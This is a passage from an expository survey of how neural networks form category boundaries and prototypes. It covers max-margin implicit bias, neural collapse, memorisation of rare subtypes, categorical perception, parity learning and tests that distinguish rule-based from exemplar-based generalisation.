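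### A formula for typicality

The experiments on images concern averages of pixels, which are very different from Rosch's lists of what makes something a good example of a fruit. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied networks that learn about items such as canaries and salmon from lists of their properties. The networks are linear, so their units only add up weighted signals and have no ReLUs, and the equations for the whole course of learning can be solved.

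The network learns a set of distinctions, such as animal versus plant or bird versus fish, and each distinction becomes an axis in its feature space. Let oₘᵢ be the value of property m for item i, P the number of items, and s the strength of the distinction in the data. The item's typicality vᵢ and the prototype's value uₘ for each property are then:

- vᵢ = (1 / Ps) × the sum over all properties of uₘ · oₘᵢ
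- uₘ = (1 / Ps) × the sum over all items of vᵢ · oₘᵢ

Suppose the prototype on the bird–fish axis has values of 2 for feathers, 1 for flying, −1 for swimming and −2 for scales. Without the factor 1/Ps, a robin, which has feathers and flies, scores 3; a penguin, which has feathers and swims, scores 1; and a salmon, which swims and has scales, scores −3. The penguin is a less typical bird than the robin but is still on the birds' side of zero.

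The formulas for typicality and the prototype depend on each other. An item is typical if it has the properties of the prototype, and the prototype is an average of the items weighted by typicality, so an item with a typicality of 3 counts three times as much as one with a typicality of 1. Rosch and Mervis's way of scoring attributes requires knowing beforehand which items are members, whereas in Saxe and colleagues' theory the weights come from the pattern of properties across all the items.

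On this account, the most typical bird is the one furthest from the fish along the axis. It need not be the bird closest to the average, which would be the most typical under the usual idea of a prototype.

The theory also predicts the order in which a network learns distinctions. Learning a distinction takes time roughly proportional to 1/s, so one that is twice as strong takes about half as long. Broad distinctions are usually stronger than fine ones, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Between these two stages, it begins to predict that salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon are animals and that some animals fly, but not which ones. The prediction fades once it has separated birds from fish. An item can therefore be on the correct side of one boundary and still be assigned the average properties of everything else on that side.

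### Late in training, the nearest examples take over

None of this explains which boundary a network settles on when many would sort every training example correctly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered this for linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss on linearly separable data, meaning data that a flat boundary can divide with all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. They proved that gradient descent makes the direction of the classifier's weights converge to that of the maximum-margin separator. This happens from any starting point, as long as the steps are small enough, even though the algorithm isn't explicitly set up to maximize the margin.

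The argument is short:

1. Once a boundary separates the examples, making the weights larger always lowers the loss, because the classifier becomes more confident in answers that are already right. The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights grow without limit.
2. An example's pull on the weights shrinks roughly like exp(−u), where u is its score in favour of the right label. This score equals the length of the weight vector multiplied by the example's distance from the boundary.
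3. As the weights grow, the exponential for the smallest distance becomes vastly larger than the rest. Only the nearest examples, the support vectors, still contribute to the gradient.
4. The weights are the sum of all the changes that training has made to them. Since the later changes eventually outweigh everything that came before, the weights end up pointing in a direction that is a combination of the support vectors alone.

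A separator that is built in this way from its nearest examples meets the mathematical conditions for having the maximum margin.

The direction converges slowly. After t steps, its gap from the final direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, while the loss falls in proportion to 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the gap. For the eight numbers, with 6.5 subtracted from each and a step size of 0.01, Soudry and colleagues' formulas put the boundary at about 5.54 after 10,000 steps, 5.52 after a million and 5.51 after a hundred million.

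They also trained a convolutional network, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 for far longer than usual. The table gives results for the training photographs and for a validation set not used in training.

| Passes through the data | Training errors | Validation errors | Validation loss | Size of last layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 | 20.3 |
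| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 | 27.5 |

The validation loss more than doubled even as validation errors became rarer. This can happen because larger weights also make the network more confident in its remaining wrong answers. The boundary became steeper much faster than its position improved. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came before the training errors reached zero, so the experiment is consistent with the theorem but doesn't show that a wider margin brings much practical benefit.

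### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies only to linear classifiers, or to the last layer of a network whose features have stopped changing. The loss must have an exponential tail, meaning that the penalty for an example shrinks exponentially as its score improves. The logistic loss and the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use both have such a tail, but losses with heavier tails can lead to a different boundary. The examples must also be separable, which they can't be if two identical inputs have different labels.

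A smaller condition is that the classifier has no constant shifting its boundary away from the origin. If it has one, gradient descent also tends to keep that constant small, and the result can differ from the true maximum-margin boundary. The constant makes no difference in the example with eight numbers.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result to many deep networks in 2019. Gronich and Vardi explain in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) that the extension covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. A ReLU network without added constants is one example. Lyu and Li proved that if gradient descent separates the data, any direction the weights settle into meets the conditions that a maximum-margin solution must meet.

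This is weaker than the linear theorem in two ways. Solutions without the largest margin can satisfy the same conditions, much as the ground is level at the top of a small hill as well as the highest one. The margin is also defined differently, as the lowest score for a right answer after rescaling the weights to a standard size, and an input with a low score need not be close to the boundary in pixel distance.

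The evidence from real networks broadly supports the extension. Lyu and Li tracked the margins of networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs, and found that a smoothed version of the margin kept growing. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, cites this finding as a good example of how researchers should test theories on realistic models. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the theory to work out whether a given example was in a network's training set. The theory implies that the final weights combine contributions from training examples, and the paper reports that this also holds in practice for types of network that the proof does not cover.

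In November 2026, *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* reported a similar test on networks that process sequences. In these networks, some examples' scores grow faster than others' as the weights grow. The margins of the examples whose scores grow slowest increased during training, as the theory predicted. Which examples end up fixing the boundary may therefore depend on the type of network as well as the data.

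The boundary also depends on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, did not converge to the same boundary as gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi later proved that Adam maximises a different margin, for homogeneous networks with smooth units and a step size that shrinks over time. Gradient descent's margin depends on the overall length of the weights, and Adam's on the largest single weight. Muon, a newer algorithm that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, uses a third measure of their size. In Gronich and Vardi's experiments, each algorithm did best on the margin that the theory predicted for it. These results assume an exact version of Muon, but the version used in practice relies on an approximation.

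Gradient descent and Adam can classify a new item differently after training on the same two examples. Suppose one class has a single example at (3, 1), the other has one at (−3, −1), and the boundary must pass through the origin. Gradient descent ends with weights in the direction (3, 1), and Adam with weights in the direction (1, 1). For a new item at (1, −2), the gradient descent weights give a score of 3 − 2 = 1 and the Adam weights give 1 − 2 = −1, so the two methods put it in different classes. Both methods classify the training examples correctly, and each achieves the widest possible margin by its own measure.

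No single theorem connects the early and late stages. Refinetti and colleagues' derivation relies on small weights, and Soudry and colleagues' relies on weights that grow without limit. Most real training ends between these two extremes. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of AI should be able to predict how a model will turn out before training finishes. It describes work on simplicity bias as having so far produced only parts of an explanation.

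### Depending on a few labels

The examples nearest the boundary show where a category ends better than the class means do, but there are usually few of them. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, point out that we rarely see an image halfway between a cat and a dog, so most training images lie far from the boundary. Its exact position therefore depends on a small part of the training set.

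A labelling mistake near the boundary can move it a long way. Suppose someone had mislabelled the item at 5 as class B. The maximum-margin boundary would then lie halfway between 2 and 5, at 3.5, which is two units lower than before. The midpoint of the class means would move by only 1.1, from 6.5 to 5.4. In everyday categories, the items near the edge are often disputed, like McCloskey and Glucksberg's bookends. A network that trains for long enough can therefore end up with a boundary that depends on whether one person, on one day, decided that a bookend was furniture.

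## Typical, atypical and boundary examples at the end of training

The maximum-margin theorem assumes that the features have stopped changing. In a real network, training adjusts the earlier layers along with the last one, so both the boundary and the positions of the examples in feature space change. The examples' final positions determine how the trained network represents a robin, a penguin or a disputed bookend.

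### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) followed this process in 480 image classifiers. They used three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven standard datasets, from handwritten digits to the thousand classes of photographs in ImageNet. For each combination they tried 10 or 25 step sizes. They trained each network for 300 or 350 passes through the data, usually well past the point where it labelled almost every training image correctly.

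During that last stretch, the features moved towards a simple arrangement that the researchers named neural collapse:

1. The training examples of each class gather at nearly the same point, the class mean.
2. The class means spread out as evenly as possible around their overall average, all at the same distance from it and all at the same angle to one another.
3. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
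4. The network gives each input the label of the nearest class mean.

To state the first property exactly, let h be the features of a training example and μ_c the mean of its class c. The covariance within classes is:

Σ_W = the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all training examples

The first property is that Σ_W → 0 as training continues. When Σ_W reaches zero, the last layer no longer distinguishes between members of the same class. The researchers measured Σ_W relative to the scatter of the class means, because the features as a whole can grow or shrink.

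The fourth property says that two rules come to agree:

the class with the highest w_c·h + b_c → the class with the smallest |h − μ_c|

The usual scoring rule, on the left, has weights w_c and a constant b_c for each class. A learner that relies entirely on prototypes uses the rule on the right.

Under the second property, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. The angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. The angle between cats and dogs is the same as the angle between cats and trucks, so a fully collapsed last layer contains no information about which categories resemble each other.

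Papyan and colleagues found that continuing to train networks after their training errors had vanished raised accuracy on test images by a median of about 0.35 percentage points and made the networks harder to fool with small deliberate changes to an image. However, the test accuracy of a ResNet trained on ImageNet fell from 65.4% to 64.5%.

### Prototypes without typicality

The nearest-mean rule confirms prototype theory in one respect, since the trained network compares each new item with a single average per class. But these are averages of features, not of images. The average of a thousand bird photographs is a blur that a network might not even classify as a bird. The network gets a usable prototype only because its earlier layers map all the training birds, whatever they look like, to roughly the same point in feature space.

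Collapse also erases the differences that psychologists introduced prototypes to explain. In Hampton's threshold model, a robin and a penguin are both full members of the category, but the robin is the more typical bird. In a fully collapsed network, a robin and a penguin from the training set have the same features in the last layer and therefore the same score for every class. A bookend labelled as furniture likewise has the same features as a dining chair. The network is equally confident about both, so an engineer could not find the doubtful training cases by looking for low confidence.

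The dispute between prototypes and exemplars also matters much less here. If every stored example sits on its class mean, the nearest example and the nearest mean are the same point, so a learner that uses either will give the same labels.

Collapse makes the nearest-mean and maximum-margin rules agree. For the classes {0, 1, 2, 5} and {6, 12, 12, 14}, the nearest-mean rule puts the boundary at 6.5 and the maximum-margin rule puts it at 5.5. If a network's earlier layers send all of the first class to −1 and all of the second to +1, both rules put the boundary at 0. Every example is then one unit from the boundary, so every example is a support vector. Papyan and colleagues proved more generally that if the features have collapsed and the class means are evenly spread, the maximum-margin classifier has weights proportional to the class means and assigns each input to the class with the nearest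 mean.

Training can therefore begin and end with a nearest-mean rule, but the means are different. A neuron that compares averages of the raw inputs misclassifies the item at 6, while a collapsed network, which compares averages of features it has already rearranged, gets all eight items right.

We still can't tell from this how the network will classify a new item at 5.4. The boundary is at 0 in feature space, but that could correspond to 5.1 or 5.9 in the original numbers, depending on how the earlier layers map the numbers between 5 and 6. No training example lies in that gap, so collapse doesn't constrain the mapping there.

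### New examples do not collapse

Everything so far concerns training examples. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether new images also move to the class means. In the strong version, every new image lands on the mean of its correct class. They point out that this is too much to expect, because a network trained on only ten images would then contain the best possible classifier. In the weak version, each new image lands on one of a few points, though perhaps the wrong one.

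Researchers trained three kinds of network on five sets of images. In every case, the test images stayed much more scattered than the training images. A larger training set reduced the scatter of the test images but increased the scatter that remained among the training images at the end of training.

This is compatible with the nearest-mean rule, which Papyan and colleagues had checked on test images, because a new image can be far from every mean and still get the label of the nearest one. The last layer can therefore represent degrees of typicality among new images even when it no longer does so among training images. A photograph of an unfamiliar penguin, for example, might fall between the bird mean and neighbouring means. Neither team compared these distances with people's typicality ratings, so it is still unknown whether the images far from the means are the ones people find odd.

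Hui and colleagues also tested whether collapse destroys information about subtypes. They trained a network on eight kinds of photograph but gave it only two labels, animals (birds, cats, frogs and horses) and objects (airplanes, cars, ships and trucks). They saved copies at different stages and retrained each copy to tell all eight kinds apart. The more a copy had collapsed, the less accurate it was after retraining. If ten kinds of image were merged into two groups of five and new images also collapsed completely, no classifier using those features could get more than 20% right on the original ten. This is a reason to avoid full collapse when a learner may later need to split a category.

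The loss is probably less severe in layers further from the output. In a preliminary experiment on a small network, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer collapsed least.

A different problem arises when a network has only a few examples of a class. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) studied networks that learn a series of tasks while rehearsing a small stored sample from earlier ones. The stored examples collapse into a tight cluster, while the rest of the class remains spread out. Many different boundaries then separate the stored examples perfectly, and the one the network learns often cuts through the wider class. Training a new final layer on full data from the old tasks gave much higher accuracy, so the features still separated the classes, but the network's original boundary was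 in the wrong place.

They traced the error partly to variation that the stored sample doesn't show. In a simulation with a classifier much like Fisher's discriminant, accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the information about how the classes vary. Stewart and Chater's participants took a category's spread into account once the experimenters had made it obvious. A final layer trained on a few collapsed examples cannot take spread into account, because those examples have almost none.

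### How far collapse goes in practice

Work from 2026 suggests that large classifiers tend toward collapse but seldom reach it fully. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the typical distance between an example and its class mean by the length of that mean, and get 0.00075 for handwritten digits and about 0.33 for ImageNet. They attribute the difference partly to ImageNet's thousand classes, many of which are hard to tell apart. They also note that developers usually stop training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, and train on randomly altered copies of each image, which adds variation. Even in Papyan and colleagues' own ImageNet runs, the scatter within classes remained larger than the scatter between them.

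The remaining spread differs between classes. A standard ResNet-50 labels every test image correctly in its best ImageNet class but only 16% in its worst, although the classes have equal numbers of training images. The classes with lower accuracy are more spread out. Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the training loss so that it sets wider margins for spread-out classes and penalises excessive spread. In one network, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.6% on the hard classes and from 91.1% to 91.5% on the easy ones.

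In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) also found that standard training falls short of collapse. They argue that this happens because a network can keep lowering its loss by making its features and weights longer, without improving the angles between them. They designed losses that hold every feature vector and weight vector at length one, so that only the angles matter. The table compares standard training with one of these losses, NONL, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first two rows give the effective number of independent directions in which the features vary.

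| Measure | Full collapse | Standard training | NONL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of variation within a class | 0 | 96.4 | 11.4 |
| Directions of variation among class means | 99 | 57.1 | 99.0 |
| Mean squared distance from an example to its class's weights | 0 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | — | 72.1% | 73.6% |

The more collapsed networks' features also worked better when reused on other datasets, with an average relative gain of 5.5%. Hui and colleagues found that collapse made features less reusable, but they tested whether features could recover distinctions that the network's own labels had merged, whereas Koromilas and colleagues mostly tested them on different categories. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed features may do badly at separating subtypes within a broad class.

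Another of their experiments shows that good features need only a simple final layer. Some networks learn features by pulling images of the same class together, after which engineers normally train a separate final layer. Koromilas and colleagues skipped that step and used the class means as the weights. Accuracy was unchanged on three datasets and two points higher on a fourth. Comparing items with class averages is a crude way to draw a boundary among raw inputs, but it loses no accuracy here because the earlier layers have already grouped the images by class.

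Language models classify passages of text, and their classes are the possible next tokens (words or word fragments). In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small models on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs combined a shade of colour, a variety of shape and a number, and the correct output was one of eight labels such as "red circle". The network received these labels as eight unrelated symbols, so nothing in them indicated that a red circle is more like a red square than like a blue star.

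After 30 passes through the data, the networks' features were more similar for inputs with the same colour or the same shape than for inputs with neither in common. By 10,000 passes this pattern had weakened, and the largest model had moved towards the evenly spaced arrangement of neural collapse.

The outcome is different in models trained on real text. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) analysed 14 of them, all small by current standards, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences among passages followed by the same token accounted for 79% to 91% of the variation in the features in 13 models, and 69% in the other. This share would have been close to zero if the classes had collapsed. Differences among ten broad groups of tokens accounted for only 4% to 12% in the same 13 models. In the Pythia family, the share due to broad groups peaked in the first thousand training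 steps and then fell by more than half, but it later partly recovered in four of the six model sizes.

Abrahao argues that the variation within classes is stored information. The right word within a group often depends on the context, so the features have to encode the context. For groups of two tokens, Abrahao proves that the scatter cannot fall below an amount proportional to the information context gives about which token comes next. The measurements support part of this account. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping, the average positions of a group's tokens were further apart when context mattered more to the choice within the group. Total scatter showed no such relationship, so there is less direct evidence about the purpose of most of the variation.

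Another, simpler reason may be that developers often train language models for less than one full pass through their data. Hui and colleagues note that a network trained this way does not collapse, because it never trains to the point of fitting each example.

### How networks learn rare subtypes

When a classifier does collapse, its representations of the training penguins end up at the bird mean. This may happen because the network has learned features that penguins share with other birds, in which case it should also recognise other unusual birds, or because it has memorised those particular photographs.

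In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that accurate classification can depend on memorizing individual examples. He assumes that a category consists of many subtypes, a few common and many rare, so a large training set will contain many subtypes that appear exactly once. The learner cannot tell whether such an example is an outlier that will never recur or the only sample so far of a subtype that will appear again. If the rest of the data do not reveal the example's label, the learner must fit that one example to classify future members of the subtype correctly.

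A learner that does not memorise the only example of a subtype will therefore tend to make more errors on new data. Let τ be the expected share of new data that comes from a subtype that appeared once in training. Each such example that the learner fails to fit adds about τ to its error rate on new data. If 5,000 of 50,000 training images were the only examples of their subtypes, and τ were 1 in 50,000, fitting none of the 5,000 would add about ten percentage points to the error rate.

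The argument depends on how common the rare subtypes are. If most examples that appear once are labelling mistakes, or come from subtypes so rare that they will hardly ever recur, τ is tiny and memorising them has almost no benefit. A learner that memorises rare subtypes will also memorise mistakes, because it cannot tell them apart.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea later in 2020, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They defined how strongly a network memorises example i as:

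mem(i) = P(correct on i when i is in the training set) − P(correct on i when i is left out)

If networks label an ordinary photograph of a robin correctly 99% of the time after training with it and 98% of the time after training without it, its score is the difference, 0.01. If the same figures for an odd photograph are 95% and 20%, its score is 0.75. Retraining a network many times for every example would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data, then compared the networks trained on a given example with those that were not.

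Many images in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had high scores. Removing them from the training set lowered accuracy on new images, which suggests that they were not mere noise. The researchers also looked for single training images that made a large difference to the label given to a particular test image. The two images usually looked very alike, as Feldman's account predicts.

Most of this memorisation took place below the final layer. When Feldman and Zhang kept the features of a fully trained network and retrained only its last layer on subsets of the training data, almost none of the effect remained. We would expect this from neural collapse, because at the last layer of such a network, the features of an odd photograph already resemble those of any other member of its class.

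A network that learns penguins by memorising photographs behaves more like an exemplar learner than a prototype learner. Each memorised photograph extends the category to a small neighbourhood of similar images. This can raise accuracy considerably when the test images closely resemble the training images, but it gives the network much less information about where the category ends where it has no examples.

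### Feature space stretches near the boundary

Collapse and memorisation concern the members of a category, while research on categorical perception examines its boundary. Speakers of American English are better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than at telling apart two versions of "ba" that differ by the same physical amount. Psychologists have found similar effects with colours, musical intervals and faces. Things in the same category look or sound more alike than their physical differences would suggest, and things in different categories look or sound less alike.

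Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, looked for the effect in very small networks. The inputs represented lines of eight different lengths. Each network first learned to reproduce its input, which gave a baseline for the distances between the lines' hidden-unit representations. It then learned to give the four shorter lines one name and the four longer lines another. After this training, the representations of lines with the same name were closer together than at baseline, and those of lines with different names were further apart.

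The effect persisted when a network had more hidden units than inputs, although the researchers had suspected that it came from compressing the data into too few hidden units. A weaker form was already present when the network first separated the two categories, so excessive training was not the only cause.

*Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets* (Harnad, Hanson and Lubin, 1995), a follow-up study with 12 lines in three categories, found that the changes were largest near the boundaries. Harnad and colleagues attributed this partly to the learning rule, which pushes hardest on the items closest to a boundary. They trained some networks on only the lines at the two ends of each category. These networks correctly sorted the lines in between if the input code gave similar lengths similar patterns, but not if the code for each length was arbitrary.

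Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, gave a theoretical reason for the stretching and measured it in deep networks. For an input x, let F_cat(x) measure how fast the probability of a category changes as x changes, and let F_code(x) measure how strongly a layer's activity responds to the same change. When a layer has many units, efficient coding for classification means minimising:

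½ × the average over inputs of F_cat(x) / F_code(x)

F_cat is largest near a category boundary, so the cost is lowest if the layer is most sensitive there. Suppose F_cat is 9 near the boundary and 1 elsewhere, and a layer has 10 units of sensitivity to divide between the two regions. An equal split gives ratios of 9/5 and 1/5, which add up to 2. Giving 7.5 units to the boundary region and 2.5 to the other reduces the total to 1.6.

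To test the prediction, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal generated series of images that changed gradually from one category to another, such as from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9. Before training, the distance in feature space between consecutive images was roughly constant. After training, it had a clear peak where the network switched from "4" to "9", and the peak was higher in deeper layers.

They found the same with photographs. A network trained on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs received a series of images that changed from one dog to a cat, then to another cat, another dog and back to the first dog. The early layers responded most when a tongue appeared, which changed the pixels a lot. The last hidden layer hardly reacted to the tongue or to the change from one cat to another, but responded strongly to the images between a cat and a dog.

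In these measurements, the deep layers are most sensitive where the label is in doubt, which counts against the idea that a trained network represents only the centres of its categories. Some of this sensitivity follows automatically from separating the classes. When a network sends {0, 1, 2, 5} to −1 and {6, 12, 12, 14} to +1, the distance between 0 and 5 shrinks from 5 to 0 and the distance between 5 and 6 grows from 1 to 2, even though the network has seen no examples between 5 and 6.

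Like the measures of convexity, the peak depends on the network's labels, so it doesn't show whether the boundary is in the right place. In the series from 4 to 9, the peak appears wherever the network's probabilities for the two digits cross, and some of the images in the middle are unclear to people too.

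## Concepts defined by an exact rule

An exact rule gives every case a correct answer, so we can check whether a network has put its boundary in the right place. Every whole number is odd or even, however large or unusual it is, and any two numbers have exactly one sum. If a network has learned only what central examples are like, it should get some of these cases wrong, and we can see which ones. We can't check the boundary between 4s and 9s this way, because some images halfway between them have no correct label.

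### Why similarity fails for parity

Parity is the standard test. The input is a string of bits (0s and 1s), and the label is "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s. Changing any single bit changes the label. The string 0110 is even, but the four strings closest to it (1110, 0010, 0100 and 0111) are all odd. A learner that had stored every string except 0110, and copied the label of the nearest one, would wrongly label 0110 "odd".

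Prototypes don't help with parity either. The odd strings of three bits are 001, 010, 100 and 111, and the even ones are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Both classes have the same average, (½, ½, ½), so neither has typical members. Their covariances are also identical, so Fisher's linear discriminant can't separate them. If all strings of n bits are equally common, the two classes differ only in statistics that involve all n bits at once. Refinetti and colleagues found that networks learn from simple statistics first, and for parity these contain no information about the label.

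### Why gradient training finds parity hard

The difficulty is not that networks can't represent parity. If s is the number of 1s in a three-bit string, two ReLUs are enough to fold the count back and forth:

s − 2 · max(0, s − 1) + 2 · max(0, s − 2)

This equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 when s is 0, 1, 2 and 3. Longer strings need more folds.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network on a harder version of the parity task, in which the label depends on a randomly chosen subset of the bits and the network has to discover which ones. The network was wide enough to represent any parity rule in the experiment, but its accuracy fell as the strings got longer. At about 30 bits, it was still no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

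Their explanation concerns the gradient, which training uses to decide how to change the weights. A string of d bits has 2^d subsets, each with its own parity rule, and any two of these rules agree on exactly half of all strings. A network that has found five of six relevant bits and ignores the sixth therefore still scores 50%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, at any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the possible rules is at most:

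G² / 2^d

Here G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. With 30 bits, the divisor is more than a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever rule produced the labels. The bound holds for any architecture, so simply adding layers or units doesn't solve the problem.

However, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that this bound alone does not prove that stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses small batches of examples, cannot learn parity, and suggests that carefully chosen starting weights might make learning possible. The examples contain enough information to identify the relevant bits, since a standard method for solving linear equations finds them quickly if all the labels are correct.

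Networks also succeed when only a few bits matter. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits in which two, three or four bits determined the label. With suitable settings, every kind reached perfect accuracy in at least a fifth of its runs. The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the string's length, and the power was higher when more bits mattered. In most cases accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that training had been gradually strengthening the right solution while accuracy was still near chance, so the sudden rise was not a lucky guess.

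The type of network matters too. Most language models are transformers, in which each position in a text can draw on information from many others at once. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) compares rules by their average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that would change the label, averaged over all strings. For strings of n bits, this is 1 if the label depends only on the first bit, grows like √n if the label is the majority bit, and is n, the maximum, for parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) therefore calls parity the most sensitive Boolean function.

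Hahn and Rofin proved that when a transformer computes such a sensitive rule on long strings, tiny random changes to its weights change many of its answers. Training rarely finds such weights, and solutions that work on short strings tend to fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and can keep a running tally, learn parity easily and extend it correctly to longer strings.

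### Writing down the steps

A transformer can compute parity by writing down a running tally. For 0110, it would write 0, 1, 0, 0, where each digit gives the parity so far and depends only on the previous digit and one new bit. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained to write such steps were always right on strings of 8 to 256 bits. With the steps erased, their accuracy fell to about 50%. Some transformers also learned parity without writing steps, in 15 of 18 runs, but they needed much denser feedback during training than a single final label. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, in which the guarantee for learning parity is much more favourable when the network writes intermediate steps.

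A network can also learn a rule with written steps and then apply it without writing them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed the steps a few at a time during training until the network gave the answer immediately. They proved that this works in a simplified transformer for parity over a hidden subset of bits, a rule that is computationally hard to learn from labels alone.

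Their experiments also covered related tasks, such as keeping a running total that returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number. As the networks absorbed more steps in these tasks, however, they became less accurate on inputs whose totals were distributed differently from those in training. Even a network that starts with the correct procedure can therefore end up using a shortcut that sorts ordinary cases correctly but fails on unusual ones.

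### Six ways to divide eight objects

Parity also appears in a classic 1961 experiment on people by the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins, which used eight objects that differed in three two-valued features. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a 1994 replication with 120 participants, in which the objects were squares or triangles, large or small, with solid or dotted lines inside. There are essentially six ways to divide such a set into two groups of four.

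The table shows each object as three bits. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) gives the six divisions and ranks them by how difficult people find them. The fourth column shows how many of the eight objects a learner would classify correctly by choosing the class with the nearer mean.

| Type | Members | Rule | Right by nearest mean | Difficulty for people |
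|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | First bit is 0 | 8 | Easiest |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | First two bits match | None (all tied) | Second |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | First bit is 0, but 101 replaces 011 | 4 (4 tied) | Joint third |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | At least two bits are 0 | 8 | Joint third |
| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | First bit is 0, but 111 replaces 011 | 6 | Joint third |
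| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | Even number of 1s | None (all tied) | Hardest |

Type IV is ideal for a prototype learner, since its members are 000 and the three objects closest to it. Type II has no useful prototype, because both groups have the same average, yet people learn it faster than Type IV. They seem to use a short rule when there is one. Type VI is parity, and people find it the hardest of the six.

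Marinescu and colleagues showed that suitable earlier training can lead a network to share people's preference for Type II over Type IV, which would not be expected of a network that starts from class means. They generated 10,000 practice concepts from a grammar that favours short logical formulas, then adjusted a network's starting weights so that it could learn each concept from a few examples. On the six types, its errors mostly followed the human order, except that Type II was harder than Type III when the practice concepts contained many wrong labels.

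On another task, which used four features, the specially trained network's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers. The same network with random starting weights gave all 16 objects the same probability, 0.52. We can infer little from this about how an ordinary network would eventually divide the objects, because that network had barely begun to learn.

*Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024) trained a network on practice problems written by a language model instead of generated by a grammar. The network learned the six types much faster than people. It stopped improving after four blocks of trials, while people kept improving on most types until the end. In data from a replication of Types I to IV, it was the best model of individual choices slightly more often than any of its seven rivals, but its lead over the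 runner-up was within the margin of error. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) also found that a specially tuned language model closely matched people, in this case on 112 logical rules. In these studies, a network's resemblance to people depends heavily on what it learned beforehand.

### Telling rules from exemplars

A learner can sort all its examples correctly either by applying a rule or by comparing whole objects. To tell which method it uses, researchers need a new case on which the two give different results. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, designed the partial-exposure test for this purpose.

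Suppose a learner sees three labelled objects:

- a green diamond, called a "dax"
- a purple diamond, called a "fep"
- a purple circle, also called a "fep"

The test object is a green circle. The simplest rule that fits the examples is that green things are daxes, so a rule-based learner answers "dax". An exemplar-based learner has no clear answer, because the green circle has the same colour as the dax and the same shape as one of the feps.

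In a control condition, the learner never sees the purple circle. Both kinds of learner should answer "dax", because the green circle's shape doesn't match any example. The researchers measure reliance on exemplars by how much accuracy drops when they add the purple circle, although the rule stays the same.

Dasgupta and colleagues found such drops in networks trained on text and photographs. One network learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with the word "film" in place of shape. Its accuracy on the missing combination was 84% in the control condition and 30% in the partial-exposure test. A score below 50% means that the network was often following the word instead of the sentiment, so part of the drop came from how easy the word was to learn. When a network was trained on photographs of faces, adding correctly labelled photographs of blond women moved its boundary so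 that it recognised fewer blond men as men (60%, against 75% without them).

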